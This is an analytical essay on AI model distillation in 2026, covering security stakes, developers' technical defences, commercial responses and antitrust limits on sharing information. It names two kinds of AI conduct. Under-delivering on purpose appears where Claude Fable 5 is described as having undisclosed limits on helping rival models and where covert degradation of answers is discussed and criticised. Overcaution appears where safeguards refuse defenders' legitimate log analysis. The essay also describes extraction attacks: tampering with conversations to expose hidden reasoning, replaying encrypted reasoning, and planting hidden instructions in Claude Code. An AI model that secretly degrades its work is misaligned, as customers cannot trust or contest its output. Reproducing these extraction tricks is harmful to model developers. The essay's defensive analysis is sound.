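| A Canadian start-up distils an office assistant through false accounts | Yes | Hardly |

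Paying the lab whose model was copied could settle a complaint about ownership, but it would not make a dangerous capability any safer. An American lab that loses customers to a distilled chatbot has a commercial complaint, but that loss alone is not a national security problem.

Anyone who argues for stopping distillation on security grounds has to show that the capability is dangerous and that the recipient would not soon have gained it anyway. The evidence of danger is reasonably good in cybersecurity. According to a comment on *Distilling The Moat*, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company's network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

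The evidence about distillation's contribution is much weaker. Just Security cites dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The contracts show the military wants those models, but not that the useful parts came from Claude or GPT. Sokhansanj wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities, and whether existing open-weight models would provide the same help.

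Stopping distillation would probably delay the spread of capabilities. In July the UK institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. If distillation accounted for two months of progress, preventing it would give defenders two more months to fix their software. That could be very valuable if they used the time well, but the capability would still spread.

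Defenders sometimes need the open models too. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, its security team asked leading American models to help analyse the attack. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers to examine more than 17,000 log entries. A security policy that denied defenders such models could therefore do some harm.

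The security argument also applies to models that nobody copied. If an American lab developed a dangerous capability by itself and published the weights, China's military could download them the same day.

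## How far technical defences can prevent copying

An answer that is useful to a paying customer is usually also useful for training a rival's model. If a mathematician asks a model for a proof, a lab that wants proofs as training data can send the same request. Leaving out some of the steps makes the proof less useful to both of them. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, use this example to argue that no change to individual answers is likely to stop distillation. They expect customers to choose a better model with weak defences over a well-defended one that is harder to use.

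Developers have therefore concentrated on the original reasoning traces, which copiers want and most customers can do without.

### Anthropic's October measures

Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning to API customers in encrypted blocks. The customer's software can't read these blocks, but it sends them back with each new message so that Claude can continue its earlier reasoning. Copiers found that they could sometimes get Claude to print the reasoning by altering earlier parts of the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the remedy. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if any of these have changed. Developers can instead choose to have the API remove the affected blocks, and Claude then answers without them.

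Anthropic first applied this check to API accounts created since 31 August 2026, because it sees the most abuse among new accounts. On its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the check covers every API account. On these and some other recent models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it, so a copier who loses an account can no longer carry its conversations over to a new one.

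Anthropic also added a two-stage system of classifiers, separate models that look for attempts to extract reasoning. In such systems, a classifier that uses little compute usually screens every request, and a more careful one examines those it flags. If the first flagged 2% of honest requests and the second wrongly confirmed 4% of those, the system would block 0.08% of honest requests. Anthropic puts its actual rate at under 0.1%, according to 日本時事新聞. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers the system about as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to make biological weapons.

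These measures burden both developers and Anthropic. Some developers have to rewrite software that shortens long conversations or changes Claude's tools partway through. Those who drop the reasoning blocks instead may pay for many more output tokens. Anthropic charges for requests it blocks, including those it blocks by mistake. It also loses revenue from the tens of thousands of accounts it has linked to distillation and banned.

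Anthropic says distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The estimate of a 90 to 99% reduction comes from this figure. Anthropic describes the evidence as early.

The figure measures how much text copiers got, not how much their models learned. If distillers had been extracting 100 billion reasoning tokens a month, they would still get 1 to 10 billion after the reduction, or between 100,000 and 1 million traces of 10,000 tokens each. Muennighoff and his colleagues greatly improved a student model's mathematics with 1,000 traces, so a copier that chose its questions well could still learn a lot from what remained.

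Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises. If some copiers switched to a method its classifiers miss, measured extraction would fall by more than actual extraction. The figure does not cover copying from ordinary answers or using Claude to grade a student model's work, because neither requires the hidden reasoning.

### What an error rate of 0.1% means

A classifier that wrongly blocks only 0.1% of honest requests would still block 100,000 out of 100 million. The share of blocked requests that come from honest customers depends on how much distillation there is. The table assumes 100 million honest requests, and classifiers that block 0.1% of them and 95% of the distillers' requests.

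| Requests from distillers | Distillers' requests blocked | Honest requests blocked | Honest share of all blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 9.5 million | 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 950,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 100,000 | 91% |

The same classifiers therefore appear very accurate during a large copying campaign and rather inaccurate after it stops. In the case shown in the last row, a company that banned any account with one blocked request would mostly be banning legitimate customers.

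Mistaken blocks also accumulate over long tasks. A coding agent might send 500 requests while working on one program. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of being blocked by mistake, the agent would hit at least one such block in 39% of tasks (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). In practice the mistakes are probably concentrated among customers whose work resembles extraction, such as researchers who study how models reason. Classifiers that most customers never notice would then block these few constantly.

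### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's campaign reports show why the labs began to protect encrypted reasoning. The operators OpenAI caught in the summer of 2026 moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and had the model write it out. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI counted attempts, so the number of successes is unknown.

OpenAI now ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it, much as Anthropic does, and prevents older, less protected models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. It trains its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning. Classifiers check the requests and the output, including the values a model passes to outside tools, where reasoning could leak without appearing in the answer.

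OpenAI tested these defences by having six models try to extract reasoning. The models could adapt their approach but saw only what an outside customer would see.

| What the attackers tried to extract | Average success against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences | Average success against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
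| Reasoning about the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If the rates for earlier questions applied to the 16,000 requests in July, successes would fall from 8,640 to 32. This comparison is rough because human operators may be better or worse than OpenAI's attacking models. The model and the defences also changed at the same time, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop.

OpenAI didn't publish how often the new defences block legitimate requests, and a system that refused everything would also reduce the attack success rate to zero. Still, the test is good evidence that OpenAI has closed the routes it knew about, since adaptive attackers usually find weaknesses that a fixed list of attacks would miss.

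Hiding a model's reasoning is a drawback for customers who aren't trying to copy it. The blogger Andrew O'Shei objects in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to see when an agent is going wrong. A summary may leave out the step at which the agent stopped following its instructions. But summaries can also keep passwords and API keys out of the visible text, as Javaheri and colleagues point out.

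### What a copier can rebuild from a summary

Even if the original traces are perfectly protected, a copier can still use the summaries and answers. Javaheri and colleagues tested whether these are enough for a copier that continues with reinforcement learning (RL) after distillation. Earlier studies had generally judged a defence by testing the student model straight after distillation, before any RL.

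The first experiment used open models so that the researchers could compare summaries with the real traces. The teacher was a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and the student was a Llama model with 3 billion. Another model summarised the teacher's traces, and a weak model then expanded each summary into an approximate trace. The expanded traces needed only to be about as useful for training as the originals, not to match them. Straight after distillation, the student trained on the expanded traces did worse than the one trained on the real traces, but after reinforcement learning there was essentially no gap on the two harder mathematics tests.

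The team then repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They obtained the full hidden traces for Claude and GPT through a flaw that researchers had disclosed to the companies. Google had already fixed the flaw in Gemini, so the team could not compare full traces with summaries for that model. For Claude and GPT, the students again performed about equally well after RL, whether they had learned from full traces or expanded summaries.

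RL can close the gap, but a model learns from a hard problem this way only if it solves it at least occasionally. If a model makes 64 attempts at a problem and each has a 0.1% chance of success, it has only a 6% chance of solving the problem even once. At 1% per attempt, that chance is 47%, and at 2% it is 73%. Distillation therefore only has to raise the student's success rate far enough for RL to have something to reward, and a rough reconstruction of the teacher's reasoning may do that nearly as well as the original.

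In OpenAI's cybersecurity experiment, by contrast, the student trained on full traces kept a clear lead even after RL. But OpenAI gave its students only a light round of RL and a different kind of task, and there is no sign that it expanded the summaries first. Javaheri and his colleagues tested only mathematics and ran RL only on models with up to 3 billion weights, far smaller than the models Chinese labs train. Summaries probably slow copiers on some tasks, but the Oxford-led experiments make it hard to believe that summaries protect a skill that a program can check, such as mathematics, against a lab with plenty of computing power for RL.

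### Detecting a campaign from its questions

If a developer can't make its answers useless to copiers, it can try to find the copiers and close their accounts. A careful copier can disguise its payment details, internet addresses and timing, but it still has to send its questions to the developer.

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026), an independent researcher, studied how much those questions reveal on their own. Khilar added simulated campaigns to about a million real messages to a public chatbot. Each campaign's 50 accounts together sent about 1,640 requests a week, so that no account was busier than an ordinary user. The monitor looked for groups of accounts whose questions moved together in an unusual way. Khilar developed it on one set of weeks, then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks.

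The table gives the results for those 17 weeks.

| Simulated campaign | Share of weeks in which the monitors caught it |
|---|---|
| Mathematics questions taken from a training dataset | 86–100%, depending on the version of the monitor |
| The same campaign, half hidden among ordinary questions | 50–96% for the best version, 0% for two others |
| Real users' questions, chosen to favour mathematics | 4% or less |

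The monitors raised a false alarm in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. Monitors that examined one account at a time had caught almost nothing in the development weeks.

Campaigns that evaded detection were also less effective at copying. Khilar trained a small student model on the answers that each campaign would have collected from 3,000 requests, then tested it on school mathematics problems. Answers from the easily detected campaign raised the student's score by 10.4 percentage points. Answers from the best campaign that escaped every monitor raised it by 4.4 points, or 42% as much, because that campaign had to ask questions that looked natural. This is encouraging for developers, but the result comes from one very small student and a test of 400 problems, on which 4.4 points is about 18 problems.

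Detection can also come too late. The monitor usually caught the obvious campaign at the end of its first week, when the student had already gained 8.8 points. Six times as many requests, about 10,000, would have raised the gain only to 15.9 points, so the copier already had more than half of the benefit. The developer can close the accounts at that point, but the copier keeps the answers already collected.

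#### Why honest customers set the limit

Ordinary users coordinate too. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, and a company may run the same script from ten accounts. A campaign stands out only if it is more unusual than the most unusual of these honest groups. Khilar states the limit mathematically:

chance of detection ≤ α / π

Here α is the false-alarm rate the developer will accept, and π is the chance that an honest group behaving exactly like the campaign appears in a given week. If such a group appears in one week out of five and the developer accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, a monitor that sees only the questions can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time.

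The monitors detect a sudden interest shared across accounts, whatever its cause. When Khilar simulated an honest customer using ten accounts to test a model on mathematics problems, the monitors flagged the activity about as often as they flagged distillation.

A more serious problem is that copiers could be much rarer in a large service than in these tests, where simulated copiers made up 14 to 50% of the accounts. In a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 copiers would be 0.05%. Khilar found no monitor that worked reliably when copiers were 2.5% of the accounts or fewer. The detection rates above therefore come from a small, favourable setting, and a large API provider should expect much lower rates if it monitors questions alone.

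The questions that accounts ask become more useful for detection once a developer has found part of a campaign by other means. Starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method recovered 96 to 100% of the full set, though it relied on thresholds and a campaign size that a real developer wouldn't know in advance. Anthropic linked the accounts in the Alibaba campaign partly because they all used one fixed prompt. The accounts, just over 3,500 in total, also averaged several hundred exchanges a day each, which is conspicuously heavy use.

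Resellers are much harder to catch. In another case that Anthropic reported, an operation forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, about six per account per day. The customers were real people asking questions for their own purposes, so if the operator keeps the answers for training, the developer can't distinguish the traffic from ordinary use by examining the questions. Khilar didn't simulate such an operation, and calls doing so the most important remaining experiment.

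### Altering the answers

Some researchers have tried to make answers that people can use but student models can't learn from. In 2025, Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling, which shifts the teacher model's choice of words towards those that would make a student trained on them perform worse. The teacher's answers also get worse, because a wording that harms the student's training may be a worse step in the argument.

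Javaheri and colleagues tested this method on a small Qwen student at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. Even the mildest would take a model from solving 80% of problems to solving 72%, a loss few companies would accept in a product they sell. The method harmed the student at first, but after RL, the students trained on the two milder versions performed almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers. Only the strongest version had a lasting effect, and it made the teacher so bad that there was little worth copying.

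#### Making different accounts get the same answer

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the variety of answers a copier can collect without lowering the quality of each answer. A model uses random numbers to choose among likely words, so it normally answers the same question differently each time. The method derives those numbers from the meaning of the question and from how many similar questions the account has already asked. A single account still gets an independent answer each time, but if 50 accounts each ask the same question for the first time, they all get the same answer.

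If a copier sent the sentence about milk from the earlier example once from each of 1,000 accounts, it would normally get mostly "coffee" but sometimes "tea". Under this method, it would get the same word all 1,000 times and learn nothing about the other.

For the simplest version of their method, which ignores the content of the question, Diao and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between the student's performance on its training data and on new data. Without the method, this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT), where K is the number of accounts the copier uses and T is the number of requests from each. With the method, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, so extra accounts no longer lower it. For a copier with 50 accounts, the method makes the limit about seven times as large (√50 ≈ 7.1). Diao and colleagues argue that this reflects a real difference in the gap itself.

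They also tested the full method on mathematics and programming, with a large Qwen teacher and three students of 7 or 8 billion weights each. The students became less accurate, but the answers that a single user saw kept their quality.

This is the most attractive of the altered-output defences because honest individuals lose nothing, but it has weaknesses. A copier loses variety only where its accounts ask similar questions, and there are many different programming problems to ask about. The guarantee applies to each account separately, so a company whose fifty employees have their own accounts would get repeated answers just as a copier would. A loss of accuracy straight after distillation also may not last, because a student needs only an occasional success for RL to build on.

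#### Worsening answers in secret

A developer can also give worse answers only to the accounts it suspects. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended silently degrading answers as one countermeasure for US companies. A copier who gets subtly bad answers may train on them for weeks, instead of learning from an error message that it needs a new account.

Anthropic applied a related idea based on what a request was for. Claude Fable 5 (system card dated June 2026) had undisclosed limits on its help with developing competing models.

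The main objection is that honest customers can't contest a decision they don't know about. At the same 0.1% error rate, 100,000 of 100 million honest requests would get a worse answer with no warning. A customer whose request fails can try again or complain, but one who gets faulty code that looks plausible may put it into a hospital's booking system. Researchers who compare models would also publish wrong results if a developer mistook their tests for distillation, as Khilar's monitor did.

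Limits on competing work are also a problem because much ordinary AI research could contribute to a competing model. A university group building a small language model needs the same help with training code as a start-up trying to challenge Anthropic. If Claude's help is deliberately weakened without disclosure, neither group can tell whether its idea failed or the help was at fault. Customers would also have reason to doubt every disappointing answer, even those that had not been weakened.

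An open refusal avoids these harms, and the developer loses only the element of surprise. With Anthropic's newer protection for reasoning, for example, the API either returns an error or lists the blocks it dropped. But it is unclear from Anthropic's guide to that protection, which covers Fable 5.1 and 5.2, whether the Fable 5 limits on competing work still apply.

Open refusals can work well when a developer is willing to withhold a whole subject. Fable 5 declined cybersecurity questions, which reportedly foiled a rival that wanted to use it to improve its own model's hacking skills. But security teams lose the same help, so a developer can refuse only a few dangerous subjects and could hardly refuse to write code.

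### When a defence counts as broken

Researchers disagree about how well defences work partly because they use different tests. Javaheri and colleagues mention a 2026 workshop paper by Libon and others, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, which discusses how assumptions about the copier can change the conclusion. In Javaheri and colleagues' own results, for example, the milder versions of antidistillation sampling passed a test straight after distillation but failed one after RL. After RL, the student did better than one trained with RL alone, so the altered answers still helped the copier.

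Tests could also measure how much a defence adds to a copier's costs. A copier who needs a long RL run to repair the damage has to pay for the computing, which Chinese labs now find harder to get. A defence that a well-equipped lab can defeat may still stop a start-up, or set back a lab that is short of chips by a month. Most published tests don't measure this added cost, although it may be the most realistic benefit of an imperfect defence.

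The copier's training method matters too. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against six ways of copying a model under matched conditions. In the defence experiments, the model being copied was a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, and the copy had 7 billion. The copier could normally make 1,000 requests. Three of the defences examine the questions, three alter the answers to spoil them for training, three put a hidden mark in the answers, and one compares the finished models.

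Liu and colleagues found that the defences worked better against some copying methods than others. Even the ranking of the copying methods depended on whether they measured the student's skill or its resemblance to the teacher. A developer that tests defences against only one copying method may therefore choose a defence that fails against another. Their benchmark uses open models and small numbers of requests, so it is better for exposing weak defences than for predicting how well a strong one would work against millions of requests.

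### Marking the answers

Developers can also accept that some copying will succeed and use watermarks to try to prove it afterwards. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, too faint for readers to notice. For example, the developer might secretly divide the vocabulary in half before each word and make the model slightly favour one half. Over thousands of words, the model then chooses from the favoured half more often than chance would explain. A student model trained on enough of this text may acquire the same preference.

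Sander and colleagues found in 2024 that such watermarks are "radioactive", meaning that they leave traces in a student model trained on the marked text. According to Diao and colleagues, Sander's team could detect these traces even when only a small part of the training text was watermarked. This would give a developer much better evidence of copying than a general resemblance between two models' answers.

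A copier can try to remove the mark by having another model rewrite the answers before training, which is why Javaheri and colleagues expect patterns of this kind to be fragile. Liu and colleagues tested such rewriting with a paraphrasing model and by translating the answers from English into French and back. They found that weakening the mark could also make the student less capable and less like its teacher. The copier may therefore lose part of what it wanted, though a better rewriting model would probably do less damage.

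A mark in a student model doesn't show who collected the answers. If Moonshot's Kimi had learned from marked Claude answers, the mark might turn up in Inkling, whose developer used Kimi's outputs legally. AI-written text is also common on the web, where any lab may pick it up in pretraining. The original model's developer would need to show that the mark is far stronger than accidental exposure could produce, and then connect it with account records.

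Marking can provide proof of copying but can't prevent it, so its value depends on what the developer can do with the proof. It could support a contract claim against an American competitor. If the copier is a lab in China, the proof might help persuade a government to impose sanctions, but the student model would keep working.

### Copying moves to the least protected provider

A copier doesn't usually need one particular teacher. Suppose three companies sell models that score 90, 88 and 86 on a coding test, and the best open-weight model scores 80. The table shows the best teacher still available as each company in turn adopts a perfect defence.

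| Companies with a perfect defence | Best remaining teacher | Loss from the latest defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | None |
| The company that scores 90 | 88 | 2 points |
| The companies that score 90 and 88 | 86 | 2 points |
| All three | 80 | 6 points |

If only the company with the best model defends against copying, it protects its own answers but barely slows the copier, who can use other companies' models instead. The copier loses the most when the last company adopts defences, but that company may have the least reason to adopt them. Blocking requests would annoy its customers and mainly protect the lead of competitors with better models.

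The automatic switching that the US agencies describe and MiniMax's move to a new Claude model suggest that copiers can quickly change which model they copy. Anthropic's reduction of 90 to 99% covers only Claude, so it leaves open whether the same copiers took more from GPT or Gemini instead. If they did, copying across the industry may have fallen far less.

The same thing can happen inside one company. Anthropic's check on altered conversations doesn't apply to older accounts that use Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, which makes those accounts more valuable to a reseller. Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped weaker models from reading the reasoning of stronger ones, because a copier will look for the weakest model that can open the encrypted text.

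OpenAI advises other developers to check for leaked reasoning in tool calls as well as in answers. It also recommends keeping a record of successful attacks and rerunning them after every change to their defences, according to 日本時事新聞. Companies can warn each other about suspicious accounts. If every closed provider did all of this well, copiers would turn to open-weight models, which none of these defences cover.

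## How companies can respond commercially

A developer also decides who may buy its model, in what form, when and at what price. Any of these choices can make copying harder, but companies that changed them in 2025 and 2026 mostly gave other reasons.

### Choosing the customers

In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued ID before they could use some of its most advanced models through the API. One ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it wanted to reduce unsafe use by developers who break its policies, and did not mention copying. In February 2026 Anthropic tightened checks on accounts in its education, security research and start-up programmes, and gave copying as the reason. Copiers had most often used these programmes to set up false accounts.

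An identity check makes each false account more expensive. If a reseller had to pay $50 for every usable identity, 24,000 accounts would cost $1.2 million, more than twice the $480,000 that 32 billion tokens cost in the earlier example. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, recommend a light check, particularly for customers who buy in large volumes. That would spare most small developers, but it might miss many copiers. The accounts Anthropic reported in February averaged about 690 exchanges each. At $15 per million tokens, an average account would have spent about $21 if each exchange used 2,000 tokens, and about $260 if each used 25,000. A company that checked only customers who spent thousands of dollars would have let the average account through.

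A company can also refuse to sell to whole countries. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, "for national security reasons". In September 2025 it extended the ban to any company more than half owned by entities in a country it doesn't serve, and named distillation as one of several concerns. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The ban also sends customers to resellers and leaves Chinese labs with a large home market where Claude is not officially sold.

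Refusing to serve a specific competitor affects fewer people than broader restrictions. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access in August 2025, after OpenAI's staff had used Claude's coding tools in the run-up to GPT-5. Anthropic cited its terms of service but did not publicly accuse OpenAI of training on Claude's answers. It said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for safety tests and benchmark comparisons.

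### Withholding models and methods

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it limited access because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the programme was meant to give defenders time to fix them. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

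A limited release keeps the model from most copiers until general sales begin. Meanwhile, the company gives up sales, and smaller customers have to wait while larger ones use the model. Once general sales begin, a copier needs just as long to collect the model's answers and train on them as it would have without the delay. The delay therefore helps only if the company or its chosen partners do something useful with the head start.

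The technology blog Interconnected (unrelated to Lambert's Interconnects) doubts that delayed or limited releases would hold Chinese labs back for long. Its author visited most of the leading labs in China and concluded that some distil mainly because they lack good training data. China has no equivalent of the American companies that pay engineers and consultants to write and grade training examples, but such an industry is cheap to start, and he expects one to appear if the labs need it. He also expected losing distillation to hurt independent labs such as Moonshot more than labs inside large companies, which have data from other parts of the business. That prediction has looked weaker since September, when Anthropic attributed the largest reported distillation campaign against its models to Alibaba, one of the companies he thought needed distillation least.

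Some companies sell a finished product instead of direct access to the model behind it. OpenAI launched its research assistant, deep research, in ChatGPT in February 2025 but kept the underlying model out of the API until June. The company said it was still working out how to assess the risk that people would use the model for mass persuasion. A finished product gives a copier less control over the model's instructions and usually limits how much each account can use it. It also prevents other developers from building the model into their own software.

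Copiers can still collect answers from finished products. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The agencies also say that MiniMax collected answers from the coding tool Claude Code and used hidden instructions to try to convince the tool that it was a MiniMax product.

A company can prevent outsiders from distilling a model by keeping it for internal use. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical skill for several months. It described the model as research and did not mention copying. A company that keeps its best model in-house can use it to build the next one, but has to pay for it from other income. Customers, outside safety researchers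 and smaller competitors lose access, and the public learns less about what the most advanced models can do.

Keeping methods secret can slow rivals who rely on published papers, but it doesn't stop them from learning from a model's answers. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some of its generative AI papers. Current and former researchers said the aim was to protect Google's competitive position, while the company said it remained committed to publishing. An embargo also makes the company less attractive to researchers who want public credit for their work, and it delays universities' access to the results.

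### Cutting prices and releasing faster

A company can also try to make the copy less profitable by lowering its own prices, so that fewer customers have a reason to switch. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% in June 2025 and attributed the cut to more efficient serving. Such cuts benefit customers but hurt competing developers with higher costs, whether or not they copied anything.

But a price cut also makes distillation cheaper. An 80% cut would reduce the cost of those 32 billion tokens from $480,000 to $96,000. Cutting prices would therefore protect a company only if the copier's other costs, such as pretraining and RL, were high enough to keep the copier from undercutting it.

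Releasing models faster can make a copy obsolete sooner. Suppose a copier needs four months to match each new model. A developer that releases every six months has the best model to itself for four months out of six. If it released every four months, it would replace each model by the time the copier matched it. This assumes that a newer model doesn't speed up the copier. That may be wrong, since MiniMax began copying a new Claude model within a day of its release.

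OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 a month later. The press linked the pace to competition from Google's Gemini 3, and OpenAI did not say it was trying to stay ahead of copiers. Shorter gaps between releases leave less time for safety tests, and everyone who uses the model bears that risk. Business customers also have to retest their software more often.

### Selling permission to distil

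Some of the labs' customers would pay for the right to train on a model's answers. *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that Anthropic's usage policy forbids training any AI model on Claude's outputs without prior permission, so Anthropic could in principle sell that permission.

Wildeford and Bearman point out that Google Cloud and OpenAI already offer official ways to distil their models. OpenAI's version lets a customer use a large OpenAI model to train a smaller one, but the smaller one is also OpenAI's and stays on the company's servers. That suits a business that wants a cheaper assistant for its own staff, but not a start-up that wants to own its model.

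Apple seems to have bought something closer to a licence to distil. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini. The Information later reported that the deal allows Apple to distil Gemini into smaller models. Bloomberg had put the price at about $1 billion a year. Neither company presented the agreement as a response to copying.

Whether a licence makes sense depends on who is asking:

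| Customer | What distillation saves the customer | What the lab would lose in sales | Fees that benefit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company building a model for hospital billing | $3 million | $500,000 | Between $500,000 and $3 million |
| A rival with a general-purpose model | $50 million | $200 million | None |

The figures are invented, but they suggest why labs might license specialised models and still refuse their main competitors. They also leave out other labs, which may lose customers to the new model without receiving any of the fee. A licence would also do little to prevent the campaigns Anthropic has reported, because Anthropic refuses to deal with the labs behind them.

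### Why it is hard to refuse a copier alone

A distiller who pays its bills is a customer. Anthropic says it has given up "meaningful" revenue by turning away distillers' traffic, which came to trillions of tokens, as 许 reports. It also admits that the industry's incentives often favour doing nothing, because defences are expensive and distillers pay. At $15 per million tokens, five trillion tokens would bring in $75 million. That is less than half a percent of Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026, so Anthropic can afford the loss more easily than a smaller provider could. (A distiller who pays with stolen cards brings in much less, since the real cardholders can dispute the charges.)

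The larger problem is that a copier refused by one firm can buy from another. Suppose firms A and B sell equally good models, and a copier wants to buy answers that would earn the sellers $20 million in profit. The firms split that profit if both sell, but if only one sells, it keeps the full amount. Either way, the copier gets enough answers to build a competing model, which costs each firm $15 million in later sales.

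| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | A: 0; B: 0 | A: −$15 million; B: +$5 million |
| A sells | A: +$5 million; B: −$15 million | A: −$5 million; B: −$5 million |

If B refuses, A can make $5 million by selling. If B sells, the copy will appear anyway, and A loses $5 million by selling but $15 million by refusing. So A does better by selling no matter what B does, and the same is true for B. Both sell and each loses $5 million, although neither would have lost anything if both had refused.

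This result holds only if the copy does each firm between $10 million and $20 million in damage. Below $10 million, both profit from selling. Above $20 million, selling alone no longer pays. If the damage were $30 million, for example, A would lose $10 million by being the only seller, so it would rather refuse as long as B does too. But if A expects B to sell, it will also sell, because it will suffer the damage either way.

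The leading labs may be in that last situation, since a strong copy could cost them far more than a distiller pays them. If so, each mainly needs to be confident that the others are also turning copiers away. The example assumes that the copy hurts both firms equally, though a firm with a weaker model may lose less.

### How rivals share information

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun using the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023, to share information about distillation attempts. Anthropic had said in February that it was also giving technical indicators to cloud providers and the authorities.

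An indicator might be an internet address, a payment method that many accounts share, or a prompt that a copier reuses. Suppose a reseller spreads 300 accounts evenly over three providers. Each provider sees only 100, which may look like unconnected customers. If one provider discovers its 100 and passes on their shared payment details, the other two can search their own records. The US agencies recommend that cloud platforms and services that resell several companies' models take part too.

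American antitrust law makes it risky for the firms in the example to solve their problem with a contract in which both promise to refuse the copier. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court might treat a joint refusal to serve a customer as an illegal boycott. The firms would be safer sharing evidence of fraud and then each deciding alone how to respond.

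The antitrust limits on what rival companies can share are not very clear. The Slop's *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft*, a second-hand account of Bloomberg's report, says cooperation remains limited because the companies are unsure what antitrust guidance lets them share. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but in December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

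#### The exemption for cybersecurity information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies firmer protection. It lets them share threat information with the government and each other, and exempts this sharing from antitrust law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The exemption does not cover boycotts, price-fixing, or exchanges of customer lists or prices.

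It is uncertain how much information sharing about distillation the Act covers. The Act applies to threats to the security of a computer system or the information on it, and excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Information about stolen logins very likely qualifies. An honest business customer who trains a competing model has broken a contract, but it is hard to see how this harms the system's security. Attempts to extract hidden reasoning are somewhere in between, because the developer is trying to keep that text confidential.

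The protection is also temporary. The Act lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 and again briefly at the end of January 2026, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* warned during the first gap that companies might share less without the Act's protections, including the one against antitrust claims. Congress then renewed the Act until 30 September 2026.

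A temporary funding bill kept the exemption in force until 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it until 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). In early December the exemption was still in force, with less than a week left.

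### What honest users lose

On 24 November 2026 an anonymous user of the forum Hacker News asked how a company can prove that it is not distilling Claude. The user wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of distillation and given it 24 hours to reply, but that the company trained no models. They suspected that automated tests had caused the accusation, because the company reran a set of benchmark questions whenever it changed its AI settings.

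Nobody has confirmed the story. Cornelißen notes that the user didn't publish Anthropic's message or add anything further, and that Anthropic had not commented publicly by 26 November. But the mistake is plausible, since Khilar's monitors also flagged a simulated customer who was only testing a model. A wrongly accused company would have to prove it has no student model anywhere, which is nearly impossible in a day. A longer deadline would be fairer to honest customers but would give real copiers more time to collect answers. Anthropic has closed some accounts within two hours of an attack. It could instead limit a suspected account to a few requests while someone reviews the case.

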